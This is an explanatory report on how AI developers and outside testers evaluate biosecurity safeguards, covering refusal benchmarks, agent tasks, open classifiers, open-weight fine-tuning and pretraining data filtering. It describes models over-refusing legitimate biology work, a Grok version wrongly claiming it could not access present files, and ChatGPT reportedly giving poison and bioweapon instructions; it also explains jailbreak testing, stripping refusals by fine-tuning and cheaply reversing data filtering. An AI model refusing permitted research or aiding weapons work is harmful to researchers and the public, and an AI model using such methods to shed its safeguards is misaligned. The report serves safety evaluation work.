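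Many of OpenAI's own testers could see the model's private reasoning and the internal rules of the safeguards. Outside attackers can't see either, so they should take longer to find a jailbreak. The testers retried old jailbreaks on Astra and found no material regressions. Their search for new jailbreaks succeeded in cybersecurity, and OpenAI added protections in response. OpenAI doesn't separately report the results of that search for biology, so readers can't tell whether the testers found any there.

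Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra. They used a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, which is much more than an ordinary user learns. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak has to make the model do substantially more of what OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then considers how much the jailbreak damages the model's abilities. The testers may well still have obtained individual prohibited answers.

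On its face, this result is better than that of Anthropic's public challenge, in which four people beat every question. But OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the four organisations spent, and several had tested its earlier models. That experience probably made them more effective, though it could also have led them to reuse familiar methods, which are the ones OpenAI is most likely to have blocked.

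Without filters, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only about a tenth of the severe jailbreaks in OpenAI's fixed set, but with all its safeguards on, it withstood every attack in FAR.AI's outside tests in July. The filters probably account for much of the improvement, though the two sets of attacks were too different to measure how much.

### Why SecureBio's scores are lower

OpenAI published SecureBio's BioTIER results for Astra in the same card as its own.

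| Test | Safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, severe requests handled safely | Trained refusal only | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI, dual-use requests handled safely | Trained refusal only | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| BioTIER, dangerous and dual-use prompts refused | Trained refusal and filters | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| OpenAI, benign requests not over-refused | Trained refusal only | 98.9% | 97.8% |
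| BioTIER, benign prompts answered | Trained refusal and filters | 99% | 95.3% |

The versions with more protection have the lower refusal scores. Adding a filter can only block more requests, so the difference must come from how the two organisations tested the models.

Much of the difference between OpenAI's and SecureBio's results probably comes from how each defines a safe response. OpenAI counts a response as safe if its own policies allow it, and those policies allow some dual-use help. SecureBio thinks a public model should refuse all 149 of BioTIER's dual-use prompts, as well as the 249 most dangerous ones. When Sol answers a dual-use question that OpenAI's policies allow, OpenAI therefore counts the response as safe, while SecureBio counts it as a failure.

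By a rough calculation, Sol's 66.2% means it refused about 263 of the 398 prompts. It could have refused all 249 of the most dangerous prompts and about a tenth of the dual-use ones, in which case nearly all of the shortfall would reflect a disagreement about policy. It could also have refused every dual-use prompt and only 46% of the most dangerous ones. For Astra, the refusal rate on the most dangerous prompts could be anywhere from 73% to 100%.

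The lower ends of these ranges are unlikely, since a developer has good reason to protect the most dangerous subjects first. But we can't assume the upper ends either, because models don't always refuse more of the prompts that SecureBio considers more dangerous. Reflection AI's Beam model refused slightly fewer of the most dangerous prompts than of the dual-use ones. Publishing separate scores for the two sets would replace these ranges with exact figures without revealing anything about individual prompts.

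The tests also define success differently. OpenAI trains its models to give "safe completions", which can help with the acceptable part of a request and leave out the rest. A response fails OpenAI's test if anything in it breaks the rules, and fails SecureBio's if it gives the user the information requested. A general reply would pass both tests. But if a user asks a conceptual question about a dangerous subject and gets a full conceptual answer, SecureBio counts a failure even if OpenAI finds nothing prohibited in the answer. OpenAI points out that SecureBio itself says the answers a model gives instead of refusing vary considerably in risk.

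That is a fair defence of a score in the sixties, but BioTIER can't test it until SecureBio adds its planned grading of answer quality.

The prompts are another reason to expect a gap. OpenAI draws both its training examples and its test requests partly from synthetic data and real use. It keeps the test requests out of training, but they may still resemble the training examples. BioTIER bases its prompts on a separate list of dangerous subjects. If OpenAI's list omits a subject, that subject would be missing from both the model's training and OpenAI's test, so the omission would not lower the model's score. Outside testing is most valuable for finding such omissions.

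In both tests, Astra refused dangerous requests more often than Sol but answered harmless ones less often. On BioTIER, the share of harmless prompts that went unanswered rose from about 1% with Sol to 4.7% with Astra, a bigger increase than in OpenAI's test. The difference could come from the filters, which only SecureBio's test included. A company that measures over-refusal on the model alone will miss any legitimate requests that its filters block.

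Astra's 82.9% is a substantial improvement over Sol. If the monitor performs about as it did with GPT-5.5, most of the gain probably came from the model's training. Astra was still behind the strictest models. In SecureBio's tracking during October and early November, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the dangerous and dual-use prompts, but in late October it answered only 37.3% of the harmless ones. OpenAI has chosen a very different balance from Anthropic, and most biologists would probably find Astra easier to use.

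Grok 4.7 beat Astra's launch figures on both counts at the start of October, refusing 88.5% of the dangerous and dual-use prompts and answering about 97% of the harmless ones. By early November its refusal rate had fallen to about 80%, which SecureBio attributes to changes in system-level blocking. Astra's filters could change in the same way after release, so the 82.9% for the configuration that SecureBio tested before the September launch may not be the model's current score.

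### Testing one model in three versions

SecureBio tests OpenAI's models with different combinations of safeguards. A helpful-only version shows what the model could do for someone who got past every safeguard. A version with only the filters off shows what the model's own training prevents. The complete product shows what users encounter. For this work, SecureBio follows published principles that build on an industry standard called AEF-1. OpenAI advised SecureBio on getting the best performance from the models, but SecureBio kept control of the method.

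For GPT-5.6 Sol, these comparisons showed that both layers had an effect. In one of SecureBio's benchmarks, an AI agent has to try to get around the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders. The helpful-only version of Sol scored higher than any other model SecureBio had tested. The launch candidate refused the task outright even with its biological filters off, so its training alone was enough to stop it. But in open-ended conversations with SecureBio's specialists, Sol without its filters occasionally gave potentially hazardous information. SecureBio tested the public safeguards only after the limited release, so the BioTIER score of 66% came too late to affect that launch.

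SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days in April. By the autumn, OpenAI was giving it more versions and more time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the successor to GPT-6 Astra and describes a weakness that testers could have found only by comparing versions.

SecureBio received the model on 26 October. On the DNA-screening benchmark, the complete product refused every request, as earlier models had. With its biological filters off, the model refused only 2.1%, whereas earlier OpenAI models in the same configuration had refused every request. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous part of the task with something harmless and continued. This made its help less directly risky, but SecureBio cautioned that the help might still be useful for harmful purposes.

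Because the filters hid the problem completely, a tester with access only to the finished product would have recorded a 100% refusal rate and reported no change from the previous model. The model's own refusals, one of two layers of protection, had almost disappeared on this task, and a single failure of the filter would have exposed a capable model. The helpful-only version scored 69.8% on the benchmark, close to GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%, so the model was refusing less without having become much less capable.

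SecureBio gave two reasons for wanting the model to refuse even when a filter would catch the request. Someone might defeat the filter with a jailbreak, or the developer might switch it off for a trusted user. In the second case, a vetted organisation could have received help that OpenAI never intended to give, without attempting any attack, because the filter that normally blocked it was off.

SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. A week later OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused all the requests with its filters off. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Early access made this quick repair possible. The evidence that it worked comes from the benchmark that had exposed the problem, and by then OpenAI knew what kind of task to fix. The model's refusals might also have weakened on tasks the benchmark doesn't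 cover.

OpenAI also saw the model's resistance to jailbreaks decline and adjusted its refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited OpenAI with reporting this plainly but thought it had only partly corrected the decline. OpenAI's statement covers high-risk requests generally, so the decline may or may not have the same cause as the failure SecureBio found. Either way, GPT-6 Astra's strong results on jailbreak resistance in September did not automatically carry over to a model released eleven weeks later.

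The different versions also help in measuring capability. SecureBio removes refused questions before calculating its knowledge scores, so that refusals don't count as wrong answers. Scored this way, the first filter-off version of GPT-6.2 Astra answered about 61% of the Virology Capabilities Test correctly, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. But if a model refuses mostly the hardest or most specialised questions, the remaining questions are easier and its score will be too high. Comparing the result with that of a helpful-only version is a good way to check for this.

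## BioSecBench-Refusal: hidden hazards in research tasks given to AI agents

Most of the tests so far ask a model for information, but biologists increasingly give models whole tasks. They supply a folder of data and a goal, and an agent opens the files, runs specialised software and writes up the result. SecureBio's DNA-screening benchmark was a task of this kind.

In a chat, the wording of a question usually contains most of the information needed to judge whether it is dangerous. An agent, however, may receive an ordinary instruction to analyse some data, and whether the work is dangerous can depend on what the data contain or what the result is for. A filter that reads only the instruction can't detect this danger, though the agent might, but only after it has started work.

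Missing a hazard may also matter more when the model is an agent. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can choose a biological tool, help operate it and interpret its output for someone who lacks the training. Experts may benefit too, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, because agents let them test and refine far more designs than before.

Mistaken blocks are also more disruptive for agents, since a block at any step can end the whole task. If a legitimate task took 20 steps and a filter had an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each step, it would stop about 18% of such tasks. In practice, blocks cluster around certain subjects, so some biologists will rarely see one while others will see them constantly.

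### Two sets of research tasks

In July 2026, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues published *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a benchmark for agents doing this kind of work. Most of them were from LatchBio and a Boston company called American Wetware. LatchBio sells software to biologists and acquired TwentyTwo, a biosecurity start-up whose team members are among the benchmark's authors, so it stands to gain if people conclude that existing safeguards are poor.

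Fourteen specialists wrote the 107 tasks. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and linked each to a study in which the work would have been relevant. Many of these tasks mention pathogens or toxins. The other 46 are fictional, with a clear hazard and little research value, but they read like ordinary research, and an agent has to analyse the material it receives to discover the danger.

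Wintermute and colleagues use the routine tasks to measure how strict a system is. A system that refuses one is stricter than the journal that published the underlying work. The researchers don't claim that an ideal agent would accept all of these tasks, some of which are arguably dual-use.

The researchers ran the tasks on 16 combinations of model and agent software, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each combination attempted every task three times, for 5,136 runs in all. The researchers recorded whether each refusal came from the provider's filter or from the model.

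About a tenth of the runs produced no usable result. The published rates count these runs as not blocked, so they may slightly understate refusal. A run counted as an acceptance if the agent merely attempted the task. An accepted hazardous task therefore shows that the safeguards didn't stop the agent, but its work may have been useless.

### More refusals of legitimate work

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, and so distinguished the two less well than random refusal would. The gap was wider for work that required stricter laboratory containment, but the benchmark has too few tasks at the highest containment level to show whether the pattern continues there.

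The benchmark's design accounts for part of this result. The specialists wrote routine tasks full of words that tend to trigger a filter, and hazardous tasks that avoid the most obvious ones. Many real malicious users are probably less careful about wording, so a filter that reacts to it would stop some of them. The benchmark is good evidence that current safeguards rely heavily on wording, but it doesn't measure what share of real misuse they catch.

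Combinations of model and software that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the surface text triggers both kinds of refusal. But the correlation would also be high if companies differed in how strict they are, as SecureBio found when it compared models on BioTIER. The 16 combinations also aren't independent, because six of the ten models appear twice, with different software.

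Matched prompts could separate the effect of wording from the effect of risk more cleanly. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of three biology prompts that share a task and differ only in the biological target and its regulatory risk classification. If a model refuses one prompt in a set and answers another, the task's framing can't explain the difference. An agent benchmark built this way would be harder to write because the supplied data would have to match too.

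### Blocks before the agent had reasoned

The source of the refusals is better evidence that wording matters. In most combinations, the provider's filter produced more refusals than the model. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

A filter that blocks the opening request prevents the agent from examining the data. It can therefore stop a vaccine researcher because of a few words and pass a hazardous task whose danger appears only under analysis. Evaluators also can't see what the model would have done with a blocked request. GPT-5.5 declined 4% of all routine tasks, but it received only the roughly 60% that its filter let through, and it declined about 7% of those.

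To learn more about the models' judgment, the researchers also presented the same tasks with a warning that a task might or might not raise a biosecurity concern. They asked the agent to decide whether to accept each task and to give a reason. On a hazardous task, the agent had to refuse and name a risk that a human reviewer had also identified.

GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks this way, compared with 13% when they were asked only to do the work. That is a gain of two to nine runs out of 138 (46 tasks, three runs each). Wintermute and colleagues describe the estimates as preliminary because the filters still let few tasks reach the agent.

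The extra caution also led to more refusals of legitimate work. In one combination, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of the routine tasks when judging them, compared with 4% in the ordinary test. That increase is larger than the gain on hazardous tasks. Telling a model that something may be wrong could make it more suspicious of everything, whether or not it reasons any better. These results show that a model can sometimes find a hazard that a filter misses, but they are weak evidence that it can tell hazardous work from legitimate work.

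### Counting an agent's refusal

An agent's refusals are harder to count than a chatbot's because an agent might complete four steps and decline the fifth, or hand in part of the work without explanation. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) counted a run as a refusal if the provider returned a refusal error, or if the agent cited safety concerns and submitted a partial answer or none.

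An agent may also fail because it can't do the work. *Same Biology, Different Scores*, a study of agentic biology tests, compared tasks that had the same scientific content but differed in whether they required coding. Some models scored near the top when the task required no coding but near the bottom when it did. A tester who saw only the unfinished task could mistake such a failure for caution.

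Fallback models can also mislead testers. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's Claude Code software at launch sent prompts flagged by Fable 5's filters to the weaker Opus 4.8. It recorded the switch in a separate log entry but not in the answer, so testers who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Wintermute and colleagues tested older Anthropic models, so their results don't cover this arrangement.

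### Grok 4.6 after its safeguards changed

A later test gives stronger evidence that a model's own reasoning can help. xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026. LatchBio ran the benchmark on early versions, then again on a newer version that xAI was serving under the same name. LatchBio published the results on 1 September, the same day as xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), which gives the main figures.

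Grok refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model LatchBio had tested that exceeded 50% on both. In July, the Opus models had the highest refusal rates on hazardous tasks, up to 62%, but they also refused the most legitimate work.

xAI describes LatchBio's overall score as a harmonic mean. If R is the share of hazardous tasks refused and C the share of routine tasks completed, the score is

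H = 2RC / (R + C)

This gives about 62% for Grok's overall figures. A model that refused everything would score zero, but a simple average of R and C would give it 50%. LatchBio describes its score as a weighted sum, which makes little difference for Grok because its R and C are close.

LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model, whichever agent software it used. The model examined what a task would produce before deciding whether to help. For example, it would help neutralise a toxin but decline to redesign one. LatchBio also found no mistaken refusals on its other biology benchmarks, which suggests that xAI hadn't simply made the model reluctant to discuss biology.

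Grok still complied with about two in five hazardous tasks. It also failed to complete more than a third of the routine ones, though not necessarily because it refused them. In August, LatchBio's *Grok 4.6 is a Frontier Biology Model* reported that in over 10% of runs the model had responded that it couldn't access its data, even when the files were there. If the newer version kept this fault, it could fail legitimate tasks for reasons unrelated to safety, and could also miss hazards in files it didn't examine.

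LatchBio calls the new version a significant improvement but gives no refusal figures for the earlier ones to compare it with, and neither company explains what xAI changed. According to xAI's August model card, its results come from the "final deployed checkpoint" unless stated otherwise. Customers were using a different version within weeks, so the card's safety results may no longer have described the product.

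### Filters that anyone can download

Outsiders can't test a company's filter in isolation, because they see only that the system blocked a request, but they can test openly available filters this way. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports an August 2026 test of six such filters on 33 hazardous and 40 routine tasks from the benchmark. Because these filters can't open files, LatchBio put the data directly into the input text.

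| Filter | Hazardous tasks flagged | Routine tasks flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, strictest setting | 24% | More than 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Of the three filters, Meta's Llama Guard 4 had the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hazardous tasks flagged and the share of legitimate tasks allowed. It scored about 60%, while random guessing would score 50% on average, and it blocked 22 of the 40 legitimate tasks. Qwen3Guard blocked 14 and WildGuard blocked 11.

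Even when Llama Guard correctly flagged hazardous tasks, it mostly did so under a category unrelated to biological danger. It applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to legitimate research and only three times to hazardous tasks. The legitimate tasks with the most blocks across the six filters named a well-known disease or hazard, even though the work was defensive or basic research.

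One filter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, writes out its reasoning. On hazardous tasks, it wrote a median of 343 words when it correctly flagged the task and 141 when it missed the hazard. On routine tasks, it wrote 321 words when it wrongly flagged the task and 202 when it correctly let it through. Longer reasoning therefore went with flagging a task, whether or not the task was dangerous. Reasoning seemed to help Grok more than this filter, possibly because Grok could open the data and run an analysis, while the filter could only read.

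LatchBio's post gives Nemotron an overall accuracy of about 28%, but the rates in the table imply about 52%. Most of the six filters were built to catch harmful content in general, and LatchBio could give a specific biosecurity policy only to the two that accept custom rules. The results are weak evidence about Anthropic's and OpenAI's own filters, which those companies trained on biology. They are more relevant to anyone who runs an open-weight model and expects a free filter to make it safe.

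### The cost to working biologists

When SecureBio tested models with direct questions on BioTIER, over-refusal was a problem for only a minority of them. The agent results look much worse partly because many of the routine tasks involve dual-use biology. BioTIER counts refusals in that area as correct, even though they can stop a real research project.

The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) draws on interviews suggesting that safeguards on coding agents often restrict beneficial biology. Some of the blocked work involves very little biology. In *Fable is not a useful model* (2026), the computer scientist Rob Patro recounts asking Fable 5, on the day Anthropic released it, to plan a rewrite of salmon, his widely used program for measuring gene activity, in another programming language. The system immediately flagged the request and offered to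 send it to Opus 4.8. Earlier Claude models had helped him convert several similar programs.

Anthropic relaxed the filter in August, but complaints continued when it gave Opus 5.5 the stricter safeguards. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked several models to research how a soap-like plant compound helps remove human DNA from patient samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four open-weight models completed the task, and Quick, a molecular biologist, graded their reports. Opus 5 scored 75% and cost $2.15, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85% and cost five cents.

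This is one question with one grader, as the two researchers acknowledge. People who are never blocked also have little reason to write about it, so such accounts can't show how common the problem is. But they do show that researchers can't predict when a refusal will come, which refusal rates don't capture. Constantinides and Quick recall a week in which Claude refused a basic question about DNA structure but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a scientist considers cancelling a subscription because unpredictable refusals make the assistant hard to rely on before a deadline. The writer adds that the restrictions most affect researchers in countries such as Brazil, where specialised software and laboratory resources are already harder to obtain.

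### The developers' case for caution

Anthropic replies that the danger is hard to see because people with bad intentions present dangerous requests as ordinary research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In September 2026, the company disclosed that some users had hidden the purpose of their research (McPhillips, CNN, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*).

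The benchmark gives this argument some support. If agents can't reliably recognise a concealed hazard, a company can still reduce the risk by blocking whole fields of biology, because it doesn't need to work out anyone's purpose to do so. But broad blocks also stop much legitimate research, and they were not enough on their own in July, when even the strictest combination let through 38% of the hazardous tasks.

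xAI weighs the two errors differently. It regards over-refusal as just as serious a risk as helping with misuse, because a model that declines routine work can slow down the doctors and monitoring programmes that detect outbreaks. That is a real harm, and one that a count of blocked requests doesn't capture. But xAI gives no estimate of either harm, and the worst outcome of misuse could be far larger than the delays caused by a refusal, even if it is very unlikely.

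Trusted access could ease the conflict for researchers whose institutions qualify. Other researchers can use an open-weight model for a few cents, as Constantinides and Quick did, but so can people who intend harm.

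## Open-weight models: whether removing hazardous training data holds

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anthropic and OpenAI can filter requests, close accounts and repair weaknesses because every request passes through their systems. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own hardware. They can leave out any filter supplied with it, and the developer can't see their requests. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies if a serious problem emerges later.

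Trained refusals come with the download, but the user can change them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI did this to its own gpt-oss-120B before releasing the original model in August 2025. The fine-tuned version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The released model's BioTIER score, the highest of any open-weight model in SecureBio's study, therefore applies only to unaltered copies.

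In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, each attacker has to spend time getting past the safeguards. With open weights, however, one skilled person can remove the refusals and publish the result for others to use. Wallace and colleagues note that such "uncensored" versions of many open models already exist. Testers therefore have to consider the most capable person likely to share an altered copy, even if they expect the attacker to be a novice.

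The risk then depends on whether the model has hazardous knowledge. A developer can try to keep it out by filtering the pretraining data, the large collection of text or biological sequences from which a model first learns. AISI reports that developers have sometimes cited this filtering as a reason for releasing their weights. To test the filtering, evaluators run something close to a capability evaluation on the released model, and again after trying to put the missing knowledge back.

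### BioRiskEval and the genome model Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genomes instead of human language. Biologists use such models to predict the effects of mutations and design new sequences. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. They took the model's poor initial performance on human viruses as evidence that it had learned little about them.

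Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, set out to check whether this protection would survive someone with full access to the weights. The team came from Scale AI, Princeton University, the University of Maryland, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Their framework, BioRiskEval, measures three abilities:

- sequence modelling, or how well a model predicts the genomes of viruses that infect people;
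- predicting the effects of mutations, scored by how closely the model's ranking of mutations matches laboratory measurements;
- predicting virulence, scored against published measurements of how lethal different strains are.

Wei and colleagues found that a person with the weights could recover some of the excluded knowledge with few resources, and that some of it was already present in the model's internal activity. The recovered scores on mutation effects came close to those of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not removed viruses from its training data. The researchers concluded that developers should not rely on filtering as their only defence, but did not call it useless.

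Matching ESM 2 is a fairly low bar. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) reports a correlation with laboratory results of only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match, and describes Evo 2's predictions as too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponised. The virulence results also cover only one type of virus. BioRiskEval is therefore much better evidence about the safeguard than about the danger of Evo 2.

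It is also hard to tell how much of the measured ability came from Evo 2's training. The researchers ran the same test of internal activity on a general language model that had not been trained on genomes. Evo 2 scored 53% higher on mutation effects, which means the other model reached about two thirds of its score. Some of what the test measures evidently doesn't require a genome model. The researchers also had no unfiltered copy of Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much ability the filtering had removed.

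### Deep Ignorance and language models

The evidence from language models is more favourable. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on the full collection. The models were small by current standards, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

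Their filter began with a list of terms associated with hazardous biology. The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8% to 9% of the collection. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and put back those that looked harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The team measured what the models had learned with WMDP, the benchmark of stand-in questions that Anthropic also used in its 2025 tests. Always picking the longest of the four answers to each question would score 46%, when guessing at random should give 25%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

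O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology on standard tests of knowledge, comprehension and common sense, but those results don't show how much filtering would limit a model's usefulness to biologists. A filter that discards documents because of two words will remove plenty of legitimate research, and the researchers warn that losing so much material could affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss. They expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

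Restoring the hazardous knowledge to the filtered models took more than ten times as much fine-tuning as defeating the best safeguards added after training. Companies often fine-tune open models on their own documents for ordinary uses, without trying to remove a safeguard. When the researchers imitated this by fine-tuning on unrelated text, one of the leading post-training methods quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge.

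A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Adding a post-training safeguard helped, but no combination the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. They point out that a person with the search tool could read the same material without the model, so the model's extra help may be limited. This weakness could be useful in a hosted model, because a company could train the model without the dangerous material and connect it to a restricted database only when a vetted scientist is using it.

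Other researchers found that filtering toxic text out of training data sometimes made models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data.

### Why both results can be right

A language model is unlikely to infer a laboratory fact from unrelated pages if its training text leaves that fact out. A biological model may still learn something about viruses from the rest of its training data, because proteins follow the same chemistry whether they belong to a virus or a mouse. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

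A later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), tested this more directly. The team, which included researchers from AISI, SecureBio and Oxford, trained protein models of five sizes, based on the ESM-2 design, with and without viral proteins in the training data. This let them compare each filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, which the BioRiskEval researchers could not do.

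Filtering worked better than BioRiskEval might suggest. It made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. Scaling up improved filtered models' predictions of viral mutations only about 36% as much as it improved unfiltered models' (plausible range 13% to 60%), compared with 99% as much for non-viral proteins. The loss also varied with the kind of prediction, which is consistent with some knowledge carrying over from other proteins.

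However, fine-tuning restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model.

| | BioRiskEval | Deep Ignorance | Protein models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model learns from | Genomes | Text | Protein sequences |
| Main ability tested | Predicting viral traits | Answering factual questions | Predicting viral proteins and mutations |
| Compared with | A different, unfiltered model | The same model, unfiltered | The same model, unfiltered |
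| Filtering before tampering | Weak initial scores, but traces remained | Near chance on the harder test | Clear, selective loss |
| Filtering after tampering | Quickly undone in some cases | Far stronger than other methods | Cheaply undone |

The last row makes the studies seem to disagree more than they do. Deep Ignorance compares filtering with other safeguards, most of which are very easy to remove, so filtering can be ten times stronger than the others and still be cheap to defeat. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reverse the filtering in Deep Ignorance would also cost less than $100, provided the attacker already had suitable data.

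The availability of data is probably the most important difference between the two kinds of model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can fine-tune a model could do more fine-tuning at little extra cost, but they expect good training material to be harder to assemble. Creating WMDP and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000, and genuinely hazardous material might require rarer expertise. For protein models, however, most of the relevant sequences are already public. The same filter could therefore hinder someone retraining a chatbot much more than someone retraining a protein model.

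None of the three studies measured whether anyone could cause harm with a retrained model. Deep Ignorance used small models and multiple-choice questions, and Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet translates a protein model's scores into biological risk. They also trained each model only once, so the exact differences between model sizes are uncertain.

### What a developer can test before release

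OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become, rather than whether its filter had held. The company assumed an attacker with strong technical knowledge and at least $1 million of computing, then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology.

Fine-tuning changed some scores greatly. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model outscored human experts. Testing only the released model would have missed this. The fine-tuned model still fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It also did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold for biological risk.

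OpenAI also compared the model with open-weight models that people could already download, and concluded that gpt-oss added little to the existing risk. The comparison was fairly cautious because OpenAI had not given the other models the same extra training, which would probably have raised their scores. But the reasoning weakens when one developer after another uses it, because each release can pass by being only slightly more capable than the last while the total risk keeps rising.

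The same work found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material. The filter roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data, a reduction OpenAI had not made for o4-mini. This doesn't contradict Deep Ignorance, whose filter tried to remove the subject entirely, because halving the data still leaves a model plenty to learn from. But a developer's statement that it filtered its training data is worth little without a measurement of what the model still knows.

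Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December and reported that it beat two closed models from earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on the company's own software tasks. Although those tasks didn't test biology, the results make a comparison with o3 a poor guide to what the best open models might do after retraining. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model that can run on a high-end desktop computer. Reflection AI's BioTIER score for its open-weight Beam model covers only the version the company released.

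### Making the protection last longer

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to close the gaps that filtering leaves by also training the model to do badly on the unwanted subject. Throughout pretraining, they periodically trained it to predict some of the documents the filter had removed less well. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous biology.

In the smallest model tested, recovering the medical knowledge took about three times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone, and in the largest, with about 1 billion parameters, it took 20 times as much. The method had little effect on general ability, but it reduced ability in ordinary biology somewhat more than filtering did, which would matter to legitimate researchers.

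The 20-fold figure measures how well the model predicts medical research papers. The advantage was smaller on medical exam questions, and by the end of the test the model resisted fine-tuning no better than one trained with medical terms hidden word by word. The amount of fine-tuning was also small in absolute terms. Larger models may be harder to restore, as Maiwald and colleagues also found with proteins. But the largest model in either study was tiny compared with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, so neither study can show that the trend continues to that size.

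Other researchers are training models so that dangerous knowledge collects in a part that the developer can remove before release. The developer could then publish the reduced model and keep the complete one for vetted users. Maiwald and colleagues also suggest controlling access to the most sensitive biological data. Their models needed examples from a virus family to predict its proteins well, and learned little about it from other families. If that holds more widely, restricting a small amount of data could make filtering much harder to reverse. This would do little about sequences that are already public, so it would mainly help with data that scientists have not yet published.

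## What reports of real use in 2026 showed

Companies that host their own models can see how people use them, but until 2026 they published very little about customers who sought dangerous help with biology. Two accounts then appeared within two months, one in a newspaper investigation of ChatGPT and the other in a report by Anthropic.

### Hundreds of questions to ChatGPT

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about making poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer, when OpenAI upgraded the chatbot. Its sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other leading AI companies. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the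 exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

The reported hundreds of users are the people who asked ChatGPT for poison or bioweapon recipes. Only some of them got step-by-step guides, which employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) could easily give the impression that all of them did. Without knowing how many people got help, readers can't work out how often the safeguards held. If 300 people had asked, for example, the safeguards would have stopped 95% of them if ChatGPT had helped 15, but only 5% if it had helped 285.

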